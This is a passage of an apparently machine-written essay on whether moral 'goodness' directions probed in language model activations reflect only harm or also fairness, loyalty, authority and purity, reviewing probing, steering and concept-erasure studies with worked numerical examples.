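Care can mislead people too, as when a doctor, out of sympathy, moves one patient ahead of others in greater need. So loyalty shouldn't be excluded just because it sometimes goes wrong. Supporters of the wider list can add that most people value loyalty for its own sake, and that someone who visits a friend in hospital purely to maximise welfare lacks something that a good friend has. They can also argue that leaving loyalty out takes a side, because it amounts to setting λ to zero, which many people reject.

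A probed direction could be meant to represent what people judge to be wrong or what is actually wrong. Surveys are the right evidence for what people judge to be wrong, and a direction that ignores purity is incomplete wherever people condemn impurity. For what is actually wrong, surveys are only indirect evidence, so calling the direction incomplete also requires an argument that people are right about purity. A researcher who says "goodness" without choosing between these targets is open to the same objection, that they are switching from one to the other.

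### Testing, profiles and conditional results

Researchers can avoid settling this dispute by using the contested cases only for testing. Training on them would require choosing λ, because their share of the training set affects how much weight the direction gives to each concern. Suppose the harmful anchors average 4 units more harm than their good counterparts, and the disloyal anchors average 2 units more disloyalty than theirs, with no extra harm. If loyalty cases make up 10% of the training set, the difference in means gives harm a weight of 3.6 and disloyalty a weight of 0.2, so λ is about 0.06. If they make up half, the weights are 2 and 1, and λ is 0.5.

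The first direction would give a higher score to the nurse who reports her friend, and the second would give a higher score to the nurse who stays silent. The result changes once loyalty cases exceed 40% of the training set, and a researcher might pass that figure without considering conflicts like this one. Using the cases only for testing avoids this, provided they aren't used to choose a direction either. Someone who tries 20 directions and keeps the one with the best loyalty score has, in effect, trained on the loyalty cases.

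A researcher can also report a separate score for each foundation, with no total. For example, a direction might order 97% of care pairs correctly, 90% of fairness pairs and 55% of loyalty pairs. A reader who thinks harmless disloyalty is acceptable can ignore the low loyalty score, while another reader can treat it as a serious fault.

A profile needs enough cases in every row, and the selection rule leaves too few in some. If each surviving vignette became one anchor pair, random guessing would get all 11 fairness pairs right about once in 2,000 tests, all three authority pairs one time in eight, and both purity pairs one time in four. A perfect purity score would therefore mean almost nothing. A profile also doesn't determine how to steer a model, since steering along a single direction requires a single set of weights.

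Conditional statements are useful when the results will inform a decision. A report might read: "If betraying a friend is wrong even when nobody loses by it, this direction misses most such wrongs. If it isn't wrong, the direction's scores for these cases are correct." This leaves the moral question to the reader, but including or excluding each of loyalty, authority and purity gives eight possible standards. Few readers would work through a separate verdict for each.

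Fairness cases about cheating are the best candidates for training, since both camps condemn cheating about equally. A strict welfarist would still object to including the harmless ones, and the share of cheating cases in the training set would still affect the weights. Loyalty, authority and purity cases can stay in the test set, with a separate score for each. A conditional statement is needed only where a score would change someone's decision about using the direction.

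## Whether models represent harm separately from other moral concerns

Adding fairness or loyalty anchors can improve a goodness direction only if the model's activations contain information about unfairness and disloyalty that goes beyond harm. Three 2026 studies looked for a separate direction for each moral foundation, and all three found them. However, two of the studies did not compare good acts with bad ones, which weakens the evidence about goodness directions.

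### Six probes and the angles between them

For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes at every layer of three small OLMo models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one moral foundation from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. The AI model Claude wrote the sentences, starting from handwritten examples. Each foundation had 40 sentence pairs, 32 for training and 8 for testing. In the main model, which has about 1 billion parameters, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. However, a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

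The angles between the six directions are more informative. The average cosine was about 0.26, or an angle of 75°. If the cosines were all close to 1, the model would have a single detector for moral content of any kind, and if they were all close to 0, the foundations would have nothing in common.

That may look close to a right angle, but these activations have 2,048 dimensions, and about 95% of random pairs of directions in such a space have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04. An average of 0.26 therefore needs an explanation. The simplest is that each foundation's direction combines a part that all six share with a part of its own:

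w_i = √0.26 · s + √0.74 · u_i

Here s is the shared direction, u_i is the part specific to foundation i, and all of these are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Only the shared parts of two foundations' directions overlap, so their cosine is √0.26 × √0.26 = 0.26. In this picture, the shared part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length and the specific part for 74%.

Some of the overlap must be common to three or more foundations. If the foundations overlapped only in pairs, with care and fairness sharing one feature, fairness and loyalty another, and so on, each direction would have to divide its squared length of 1 among the features it shares with its five partners. If those features were at right angles, the average cosine could be at most 0.2.

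Training six probes doesn't automatically give them a shared component. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was only 0.013. But the result depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When six non-moral probes all used the same neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, because every direction included the shift away from those sentences.

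It isn't clear what the shared component represents. It could be emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal or cruelty are usually more emotional than their neutral counterparts. Sentiment was only one of the six non-moral concepts, so that set couldn't show whether probes for different kinds of emotional text share a component. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a control for emotion is missing. A better control would train probes on several kinds of emotional but morally neutral text, such as news of a bereavement or a lottery win, each paired with an unemotional version. If those probes also had an average cosine near 0.26, the "moral" component might just be emotion.

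The component could also be harm, the possibility that matters most for the harm-only hypothesis. If so, the care direction should be the closest to the other five, because care sentences are the most directly about harm. The published cosines for the main model show the opposite. The table gives each direction's average cosine with the other five.

| Foundation | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
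| Care | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Liberty | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Authority | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The differences are small, and the directions are noisy because each probe fits 2,049 parameters to 64 sentences. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that harm is what the foundations share in this model.

The table may also explain why a clustering algorithm, applied to the six directions, grouped care with sanctity in 10 of 16 layers, more consistently than any other pair. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this is because both foundations concern protecting something vulnerable. But in all three layers with published cosines, care is closer to fairness or loyalty than to sanctity. Care and sanctity are also the two directions furthest from the rest, so the algorithm may sometimes have paired them because neither fitted well with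 the other four.

The directions showed no sign of the individualizing and binding groups, but the test was too weak to rule them out. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, and the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth for fit. Even if it had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The foundations also aren't the main way moral sentences differ inside the model. An algorithm that grouped the 7-billion-parameter model's activations without seeing the labels produced groups that barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Researchers who look for the axis of greatest variation, as Schramowski and colleagues did with BERT, may therefore find one that doesn't correspond to any particular foundation.

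The directions also depend heavily on the texts. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 of Clifford and colleagues' vignettes, five per foundation. The care directions from the two sets had a cosine of 0.19, and the authority directions 0.07. Directions for different foundations from the same set of texts averaged at least 0.4. Some of this contrast comes from the small sample of vignettes and from using one pool of neutral sentences, which makes directions within a set look more alike. Even so, a "care direction" from one set of sentences may reflect those sentences as much as care.

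### Violations in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version.

The researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand Clifford and colleagues' set of vignettes to over 200 violations of each moral foundation and a similar number of breaches of social norms. They computed each foundation's vector as the difference in means between its violations and the norm breaches or, for some comparisons, another foundation's violations.

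The test of the vectors used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations higher on that foundation's vector than posts without moral content, at least in the best layer. Learning to predict text was therefore enough to produce some separation. The OLMo results are consistent with this. The average cosine between the six directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

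The separation on real posts was modest, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable". In the median base model, a random post about authority outscored a random non-moral post 61% of the time, and one about loyalty did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so a typical layer would do worse.

Later training increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, but weakened the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B ranked the posts in the wrong order in a third of its layer-by-layer tests, compared with 4% for the instruction-tuned version. Researchers should therefore test a goodness direction on the exact version of the model that people will use. If later training strengthens care more than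 the other concerns, a direction from the finished model could be weighted more towards harm than one from the base model.

Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with one another and found that loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with gaps of only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores have the usual bell shape, someone using them to pick the right post from a pair would succeed only 58% of the time, even at the largest of these gaps. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. The foundations therefore form roughly three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together.

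This fits the OLMo table, in which care and sanctity are also the furthest from the rest, but not the division into individualizing and binding foundations. It also means that a direction that responds to disloyalty will probably respond to disobedience too, so good scores on both would be weaker evidence than two independent successes.

Emotional charge is also a possible confound here. Yu and colleagues ran a word-based sentiment tool on their vignettes and found that the moral violations were not consistently more negative than the norm breaches. But the violations' scores varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the norm breaches. The violations therefore seem to contain stronger emotional language, both positive and negative, and the vectors may reflect that.

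Finally, they steered the models along each vector and scored their answers to the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, endorsement rose or fell almost in proportion to steering strength. This is good evidence that the vectors can influence a model's outputs. However, the researchers picked the layer with the strongest response for each combination. They also scored each vector only on its own foundation, so the result doesn't show whether the care vector also changes answers about loyalty.

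The care vector comes from scenes of cruelty and mockery, yet adding it made the models endorse care more. This effect fits a vector that represents care as a topic better than one that points from good to bad.

### Moral relevance and moral valence

A text has moral relevance if it concerns morality. Its moral valence is whether what it describes is good or bad. "Nina kept her friend's secret" and "Nina sold her friend's secret" are both relevant to loyalty but have opposite valence. "Nina borrowed her friend's umbrella" isn't relevant to loyalty or any other moral foundation.

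Suppose a model has one feature for whether loyalty is at stake and another for whether the act is good. The good sentence has activations (1, 1), the bad one (1, −1) and the neutral one (0, 0). Subtracting the neutral sentence from the average of the two moral ones gives (1, 0), a pure relevance direction. Subtracting the bad sentence from the good one gives (0, 2), a pure valence direction. These directions are at right angles, so the relevance probe could detect loyalty perfectly and still carry no information about whether Nina did right or wrong.

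If all the moral sentences describe violations, their difference from neutral is (1, −1), which mixes relevance and badness equally. Yu and colleagues instead subtracted breaches of social norms, which cancels some of the badness because those acts are also odd or mildly rude. The remainder is mostly a difference between kinds of violation.

Yu and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many narrower features, to see what their vectors contained. In one Llama model, the features closest to the authority vector included one that responds to job titles such as "assistant professor" and another that responds to official guidelines, including food-safety rules. These features are about institutions and rank, and they don't distinguish respecting an authority from defying it.

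In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared good with bad using 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples written by Gemini 3 Pro. In these samples, a neutral opening leads to either a virtuous or a vicious ending. For example, somebody at an animal shelter either volunteers to help or ignores the animals. For each of the five foundations, the researchers took the difference in means between the virtuous and vicious endings in a Llama-3.1 model. Each resulting vector runs from vice to virtue, so it is a goodness direction for that foundation.

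Another probe sorted sentences into ten classes, one for virtue and one for vice in each of the five moral foundations. At the best layer, it was right 65.6% of the time in English, compared with 10% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about both which moral concern a sentence involves and whether it expresses virtue or vice.

Adding a foundation's vector to the activations mainly affected that foundation. The care vector raised the probe's probability for care-virtue by 0.113, and the sanctity vector raised the probability for sanctity-virtue by 0.313. But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised authority-virtue, and all five vectors lowered sanctity-vice. If the vectors had only less harm in common, care-vice would be the more natural class for all of them to lower. This evidence is weak because the ten probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one class lowers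 others whatever the vectors share.

Some of what the moral foundation vectors have in common may be plain pleasantness. When Hu and colleagues had the model continue the phrase "When I visited the historic temple", subtracting the sanctity vector produced disgust at the smell, and adding it produced admiration for the serene atmosphere. These continuations differ as much in how pleasant the visit was as in how sacred the temple is. Hu and colleagues also injected each vector and asked the model to name the moral principle it represented. For sanctity, the model's answer was about doing good and avoiding harm, and for authority it was "Justice". These answers fit a general sense of goodness at least as well as they fit the separate foundations, though Hu and colleagues see them as confirmation that the vectors match their foundations.

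The probes could also have learned little more than vocabulary, because the sentences had to include words from moral dictionaries, such as "compassion" or "filth". Testing English-trained probes on Chinese sentences, and Chinese-trained probes on English ones, helps check for this because the two languages don't share words. Accuracy differed by direction. For care, Chinese-trained probes were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English than English-trained probes were on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, English-trained probes did better by about 30 points.

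Hu and colleagues attribute the gaps to cultural differences, such as the breadth of the Confucian idea of benevolence. The labels also differ between the languages. In the Chinese set, refusing bribes is labeled as loyalty and holding a public protest as a vice against authority, while an English sentence about arguing for unequal pay is labeled as unfair. Many people would reject the last two labels, so a rule against current political disputes would exclude those two sentences.

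The table summarises what each study compared.

| Study | Texts compared | What a direction can detect | Who wrote the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | Sentences about one foundation and matched neutral sentences | Whether a moral concern is present | Claude, from handwritten examples |
| Yu and colleagues | Violations of one foundation and either norm breaches or other violations | Which kind of violation it is | Mostly GPT-5 mini |
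| Hu and colleagues | Virtuous and vicious endings to the same opening | Good or bad within one foundation | Gemini 3 Pro |

All three studies used language models to write most or all of their cases. A language model asked for sentences about loyalty may produce stereotyped ones that use the most typical words, which would make the foundations easier to separate than in human writing. The modest results on real Reddit posts are consistent with this. Yu and colleagues had experts review the generated vignettes, and 39 people, mainly doctoral students, rated them about as morally wrong as the originals (3.31 and 3.45 on a five-point scale). Hu and colleagues did not run a large-scale human check.

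Evidence that a model has separate directions for different moral concerns doesn't show that a particular goodness direction uses them all. In the earlier toy example, harm and unfairness were separate features, and anchors that differed mostly in harm gave a direction close to pure harm. The harm-only hypothesis can be true only if the features are separate. If a model represented all kinds of wrong with a single feature, a direction fitted to torture would also cover betrayal.

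The shared component would let a harm-only direction do fairly well on other foundations. Suppose that directions from bad to good had a cosine of 0.26 with one another, as the OLMo probes do. Suppose also that the difference between a loyal act and a disloyal one along the loyalty direction averaged 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The loyalty direction would then order 98% of such pairs correctly. Along the care direction, the average difference would be only 0.52 units, but with the same spread that direction would still order 70% correctly. A score somewhat above chance on loyalty pairs therefore isn't enough to refute the harm-only hypothesis.

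### Whether separate directions favour pluralism

Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support pluralism, because the models separate moral content into several dimensions rather than a single scale of harm. They are more cautious in their appendices, where they write that the layout of the foundations isn't a direct test of moral foundations theory and that it remains unclear how their results relate to the theory of dyadic morality.

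A defender of the dyadic theory could reply that there are different kinds of harm. The theory holds that every wrong involves a perceived victim, but a stabbing, a fraud and a desecrated grave have different victims and different damage, and people describe them in different words. A model could therefore distinguish them even if all three are kinds of harm, just as it can distinguish dogs from cats though both are animals.

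Yu and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this reply. In the Llama model, the features closest to the care vector included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Few people would conclude that these are two irreducible moral concerns. By the same reasoning, separate features for the five foundations don't establish that the foundations are five irreducible concerns.

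Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided harmfulness much more finely, training a separate probe in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harmful prompt, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy, so in one sense harmfulness splits into 55 directions.

However, the 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single component accounted for at least 95% of their variance. If the directions had equal lengths and were all equally similar, the average cosine between them would be about 0.95, a typical angle of about 18°. Nine of the ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe in one layer were also in the top ten for the data-theft probe in another, including the place names "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

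A single direction doesn't contain everything the model represents about harmfulness. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left, accuracy only fell from about 90% to 87%.

These kinds of harm can't be fairly compared with the moral foundations, which a pluralist might point out are much further apart, with an average cosine of 0.26. Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts of each kind and contrasted all 55 kinds with the same ten safe prompts, and the OLMo experiments showed that sharing neutral texts can make unrelated concepts look alike. The materials also differ, since Shah and colleagues used requests, such as for help with a scam, while the foundations were probed with descriptions of wrong acts. Each of their 55 probes learned to distinguish one kind of harmful prompt from safe prompts, rather than, say, weapons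 from scams, so the study doesn't show how well the model distinguishes kinds of harm.

A fairer comparison would take several kinds of harm, such as injury, insult, theft and neglect, and give each its own matched neutral sentences. If the directions for these harms were as far apart as those for the foundations, the separation between foundations would be no evidence for pluralism. If they were much closer together, pluralists would have a better argument, but it would still be about how models organise text, not how people reach moral judgements.

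## Testing whether the direction works beyond harm

If a model represents injury, unfairness and disloyalty along partly separate directions, a direction fitted to cruelty and killing may miss unfairness and disloyalty. Three tests can help check this, though each can mislead in a different way. A researcher can try the direction on other kinds of wrong, remove the information about harm and see what remains, or shift the model's activations along the direction and see which of its judgments change.

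### Transfer from harm to other wrongs

For the transfer test, the researcher trains a probe on good and bad acts that differ in harm, such as stroking a dog and kicking it. The same probe then scores pairs in which nobody is worse off, such as a fair draw and a rigged draw for two equally good holidays. The researcher then does the reverse, training on unfairness, betrayal or impurity and testing on harm. The results form a grid with a row for each kind of training case and a column for each kind of test case. Each cell gives the share of pairs in which the probe scores the better act higher.

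Suppose the harm-trained probe correctly orders 97% of new harm pairs but only 52% of the fairness pairs, while a fairness-trained probe correctly orders 93% of new fairness pairs. The activations then contain information about unfairness that the harm-trained probe missed, as the harm-only hypothesis predicts. If the harm-trained probe instead orders 90% of the fairness pairs correctly, either it has found something broader than harm or the pairs contain harm that the researcher overlooked.

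This comparison needs the fairness-trained probe because some moral information is hard for any linear probe to find. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), linear probes explained at most 26% of the overall variation in how people sorted texts into ten moral categories. For care and harm, the easiest foundation to recover, they explained 34%. If no linear probe can find unfairness in a layer, a harm-trained probe's failure there isn't evidence for the harm-only hypothesis.

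Transfer often works better one way than the other, and this can happen simply because one set of cases is stronger. Suppose the harm and fairness directions have a cosine of 0.3. Harm pairs differ by an average of 5 units along the harm direction, fairness pairs differ by an average of 2 units along the fairness direction, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 unit along either. The fairness pairs then differ by an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units along the harm direction, so the harm-trained probe orders 73% of them correctly. The harm pairs differ by an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units along the fairness direction, so the fairness-trained probe orders 93% of them correctly. The angle between the directions is the same both ways, so this asymmetry doesn't show that fairness includes harm but not the reverse.

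### What happened on ETHICS

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) ran a transfer test on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe on each of five parts of the ETHICS benchmark (commonsense, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue) and tested it on the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on the same part they were trained on reached 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Across parts, the deontology probe reached 67% on virtue, but the commonsense probe reached only 51% on justice, where guessing would give 50%.

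The probes' probabilities stayed close to 0 or 1 even when transfer failed. In the worst cases, average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad.

A uniform shift in the scores could produce the same figures, though. Suppose good texts score +1 and bad texts −1 in the training set, with the dividing line at 0, and a differently worded question adds 4 to every score. Good texts now score 5 and bad texts 3, so the probe classes them all as good, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. Its accuracy is 50%, but it still ranks every good text above every bad one. Xu and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the dividing line. The share of good-bad pairs in which the good text scores higher would show whether the direction itself had failed.

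The wording did differ between the parts. The commonsense question is whether something is morally acceptable, and the justice question is whether a scenario is just. The virtue question is whether a behaviour reflects a trait, so the right answer can be "yes" for a cruel act paired with the word "cruel". In the utilitarianism prompts, the model reads a pleasant scenario and an unpleasant one in random order, and the label records which came first. A perfect goodness direction could therefore score no better than chance on the virtue and utilitarianism parts.

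This may explain why virtue was isolated from the other parts in Mistral-7B and both Qwen models. It also weakens the argument that surface cues would transfer equally well everywhere, because some question formats are more alike than others.

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning and found that the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. They concluded that the probes partly rely on features of the benchmark's templates. The probes may still capture more than these features. In three models, answers tended to be less consistent when the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed more (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36), although harder questions could cause both.

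The failure on justice is therefore weak evidence that a direction trained on one kind of moral case doesn't work on another. It is even weaker evidence that the direction represents only harm, because commonsense morality in ETHICS isn't limited to harm. A fairer test would put every case in the same format and end every prompt with the same question.

### Separate directions, shared effects

Another study seems to support the opposite conclusion. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 13 models and six moral systems. It reports that the moral signal the models use lies in a shared "endorsement subspace", a small set of dimensions related to approval. Each moral system has its own direction in this subspace. When researchers intervene on the model, these directions can substitute for one another,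 though not equally well for every target.

Both results could be right, because reading a feature is different from changing it. Suppose a model's approval of an act depends on x + y, where commonsense cases vary only in x and justice cases vary only in y. A probe trained on commonsense cases learns to read x, which is the same for just and unjust acts, so it performs at chance on justice. But adding 1 to x raises the model's approval exactly as much as adding 1 to y. If approval depended on x + 2y instead, adding 1 to y would raise it twice as much as adding 1 to x, so substituting one for the other would change the effect.

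A harm-only direction would give a harmless betrayal the same score as a harmless act of loyalty, yet steering the model along it could still change what the model concludes about both. Steering can therefore make a direction look broader than it is.

### Erasing harm

The second test checks whether a direction that does well on harmless wrongs does so by detecting traces of harm. The researcher uses activations for texts with harm labels to identify the harm information, removes that information, and runs the direction again on a separate set of texts in which nobody is worse off. If accuracy doesn't drop much, the direction was probably using something other than harm.

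Removing a harm probe's direction often leaves harm information that a new probe can find in other directions. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a method that prevents this for every linear probe on the data used to fit the method. It relies on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activations. A linear probe's average score for a class depends only on that class's average activations, so if harmful and harmless texts have the same average, they also get the same average score.

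Many transformations would equalise the averages. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, in the least-squares sense:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations for one text and μ is the average list. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the harm label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the harm signal. With a yes-or-no label, this removes at most one dimension.

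The difficulty is that harmful acts are usually wrong. Suppose half the texts used to fit the erasure are harmful, and that 90% of the harmful acts and 10% of the harmless ones are wrong. The model has separate features for harm and wrongness, each equal to 1 or 0 plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pure wrongness direction averages 0.9 on the harmful texts and 0.1 on the harmless ones. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so up to a constant factor it turns the score into

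wrongness − 0.8 × harm

A drop in accuracy after the erasure doesn't show that a direction depended on harm. In this example, the pure wrongness direction didn't depend on harm before the erasure. Its accuracy on pairs of a harmless wrong and a harmless permissible act still falls from 92% to 87%, because the harm feature now adds noise. When the wrong act is also harmful, accuracy falls from 92% to 59%. A pure harm direction's accuracy on the harmless pairs would also fall, from 50% to 13%, because after the erasure its score drops as wrongness rises.

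*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this problem. When two yes-or-no labels are associated, erasing one by equalising the average representations of its two groups must either destroy the linear signal for the other label or leave some of the unwanted information among cases that share that other label. In hospital X-rays, for instance, 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After LEACE removed the chest-tube information overall, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, harm could remain detectable among wrong acts after an apparently perfect erasure, so a direction that keeps its accuracy may still be using harm.

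*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that preserves the activations' covariance with a second label, which could be wrongness. This protects the wrongness signal, but He and colleagues show that harm information must then remain within the wrong acts, the permissible acts or both.

Their remedy is to remove the harm signal separately among wrong acts and among permissible acts. Harm can then still be predicted from whether an act is wrong, but the activations add no further linear information about it. In the X-ray data, this method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear probe had lost under LEACE.

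A simpler remedy is to fit the erasure on a four-cell set in which equally many harmful and harmless acts are wrong, so that the 0.8 in the formula becomes zero. Both remedies need many texts, because the harm signal left in new texts grows with the ratio of activations to fitting texts. With 4,096 activations, 80 texts would be far too few. Nonlinear probes may also recover information about harm that linear probes can't detect after LEACE.

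### Steering judgments of injury and betrayal

The third test is to steer the model while it judges injuries, unfair acts and betrayals. Steering changes the model's activations from h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The model rates how wrong each act is, and we measure how much steering changes each kind of rating. If only the ratings of injuries change, the direction probably represents harm. If all three change, the direction may represent something broader, but a harm direction could also have this effect by acting on a shared approval signal.

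The cases should start with similar wrongness ratings. If the model already rates torture at 7 on a seven-point scale, pushing towards "bad" can't raise that rating, but it could still raise a rating of 4 for a mild betrayal.

Measuring several kinds of judgment is essential because testing only one target can miss broader effects. Yu and colleagues, for example, found that their vectors for the moral foundations also shifted answers about political ideology and general values.

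Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, measured all five foundations. They built a vector from one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, then had models answer a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The table gives the scores for Google's Gemma 4 on a scale from 6 to 36.

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
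|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Pushing towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it raised authority and purity even more and lowered care and fairness. Pushing towards betrayal also raised loyalty slightly, when it should have lowered it. Both pushes narrowed the spread of the five scores from 12.6 points to 3.7 or 4.7, so part of the apparent gain in loyalty may come from the model answering different questions more alike. In two Qwen models, pushing towards loyalty left all five scores within 0.13 points of one another. Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences and one layer, and vectors from many examples might work better.

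Xu and Sun (2026) ran a stricter comparison in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and another for utilitarianism, then scored every answer for both kinds of reasoning. In three models, written instructions to use one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors changed both scores in nearly the same way and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. The vectors shared most of their direction, which Xu and Sun interpret as a general request to apply some ethical theory. Their method can separate other targets, since vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones each moved answers towards the intended tone.

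The natural comparison for a goodness direction is a harm vector of the same length, built from acts that are equally wrong but differ in harm. Suppose pushing towards "good" lowers the wrongness rating of a betrayal by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. If pushing towards "harmless" along the harm vector lowers it by 1.1 points, the effect is no evidence that the goodness direction captures more than harm. A drop of only 0.2 points would be much stronger evidence that it does.

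A random vector of the same size is a useful extra control because it shows whether any push that large would change the answers. The harm vector is still needed to test whether a push in the harm direction would change them.

A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because a direction can carry information that the model doesn't use in its answers, or that steering at one layer can't change. When Xu and colleagues steered models along the directions of their ETHICS probes, the models became more likely to choose answer A or answer B but no more accurate. To catch a preference for "yes", the researcher can ask both "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this wrong?" If steering makes "yes" more likely for both questions, the model's moral view probably hasn't changed.

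### Tone, preferences and general approval

A direction that passes all three tests might still not represent goodness, because harm isn't the only rival.

Emotional tone is the easiest alternative explanation to test. The test can compare a widow weeping at a funeral, who has done nothing wrong, with Eve laughing as she rigs the draw. A direction that tracks tone would score the funeral lower, while one that tracks goodness would do the reverse. The steering test can also include a pessimistic-tone vector for comparison.

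The direction might also represent the model's own preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a preference vector in Gemma-3-27B that controls which of two tasks the model chooses. Changing the steering from strongly against a task to strongly in favour of it raised the chance that the model chose it from about 1% to about 99%. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other benign, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Helpful models usually prefer benign tasks, so a preference vector could be mistaken for a goodness direction on many anchors.

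Changing the model's persona can help distinguish a goodness direction from a preference direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that the preference vector also predicted and steered the choices of an evil persona, whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the usual assistant's. A researcher could have the model adopt this persona and rescore the anchors. A preference direction should tend to favour what the persona wants, while a goodness direction should still score torture as bad. The test isn't conclusive, because a model playing a villain may also represent the villain's moral opinions.

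General approval is harder to rule out, because "good" can describe a deed, a sentence or a watch. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) extended their 2025 finding that moral value distorts some models' representation of grammaticality. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad acts and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in one Qwen model the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, this model rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children −3.77, and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water 9.29.

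In some models, morality also affected estimates of what an irrelevant object in the sentence was worth. Unusual wording doesn't seem to explain the grammar result, since the correlation was still 0.40 in sentences chosen so that the different grammar levels were about equally predictable to the model.

Cho and colleagues computed a difference-in-means morality vector from 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. They reversed each activation's component along this vector while the model rated grammar or prices. Reversing it at some layers made the ratings more accurate. In the Qwen model, the correlation between estimated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

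In the Qwen model's activations, moral content affected positions on the grammar vector, but grammatical errors had no significant effect on those on the morality vector. This is useful evidence that the morality vector doesn't just measure general approval. However, Cho and colleagues describe the contrast behind it as virtuous versus harmful actions. The bad acts include setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami, and the good ones include smuggling water into a war zone. Harm, rather than immorality in general, could therefore be distorting the grammar ratings.

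### Reading the results together

The table lists the main patterns, assuming that all cases use one format, that raters see no harm in the "harmless" ones, and that the erasure was fitted on a balanced set.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The harm-trained direction fails on harmless wrongs, probes trained on those wrongs succeed, and steering moves only ratings of injury | The harm-only hypothesis |
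| The direction fails on harmless wrongs, but steering moves ratings of every kind of wrong | A harm direction that feeds into a shared approval signal |
| The direction fails on harmless wrongs, and so do probes trained on them | Neither side, because linear probes can't read the information in that layer |
| The direction succeeds on harmless wrongs, but falls to chance after the erasure | A direction that detects harm in those cases after all |
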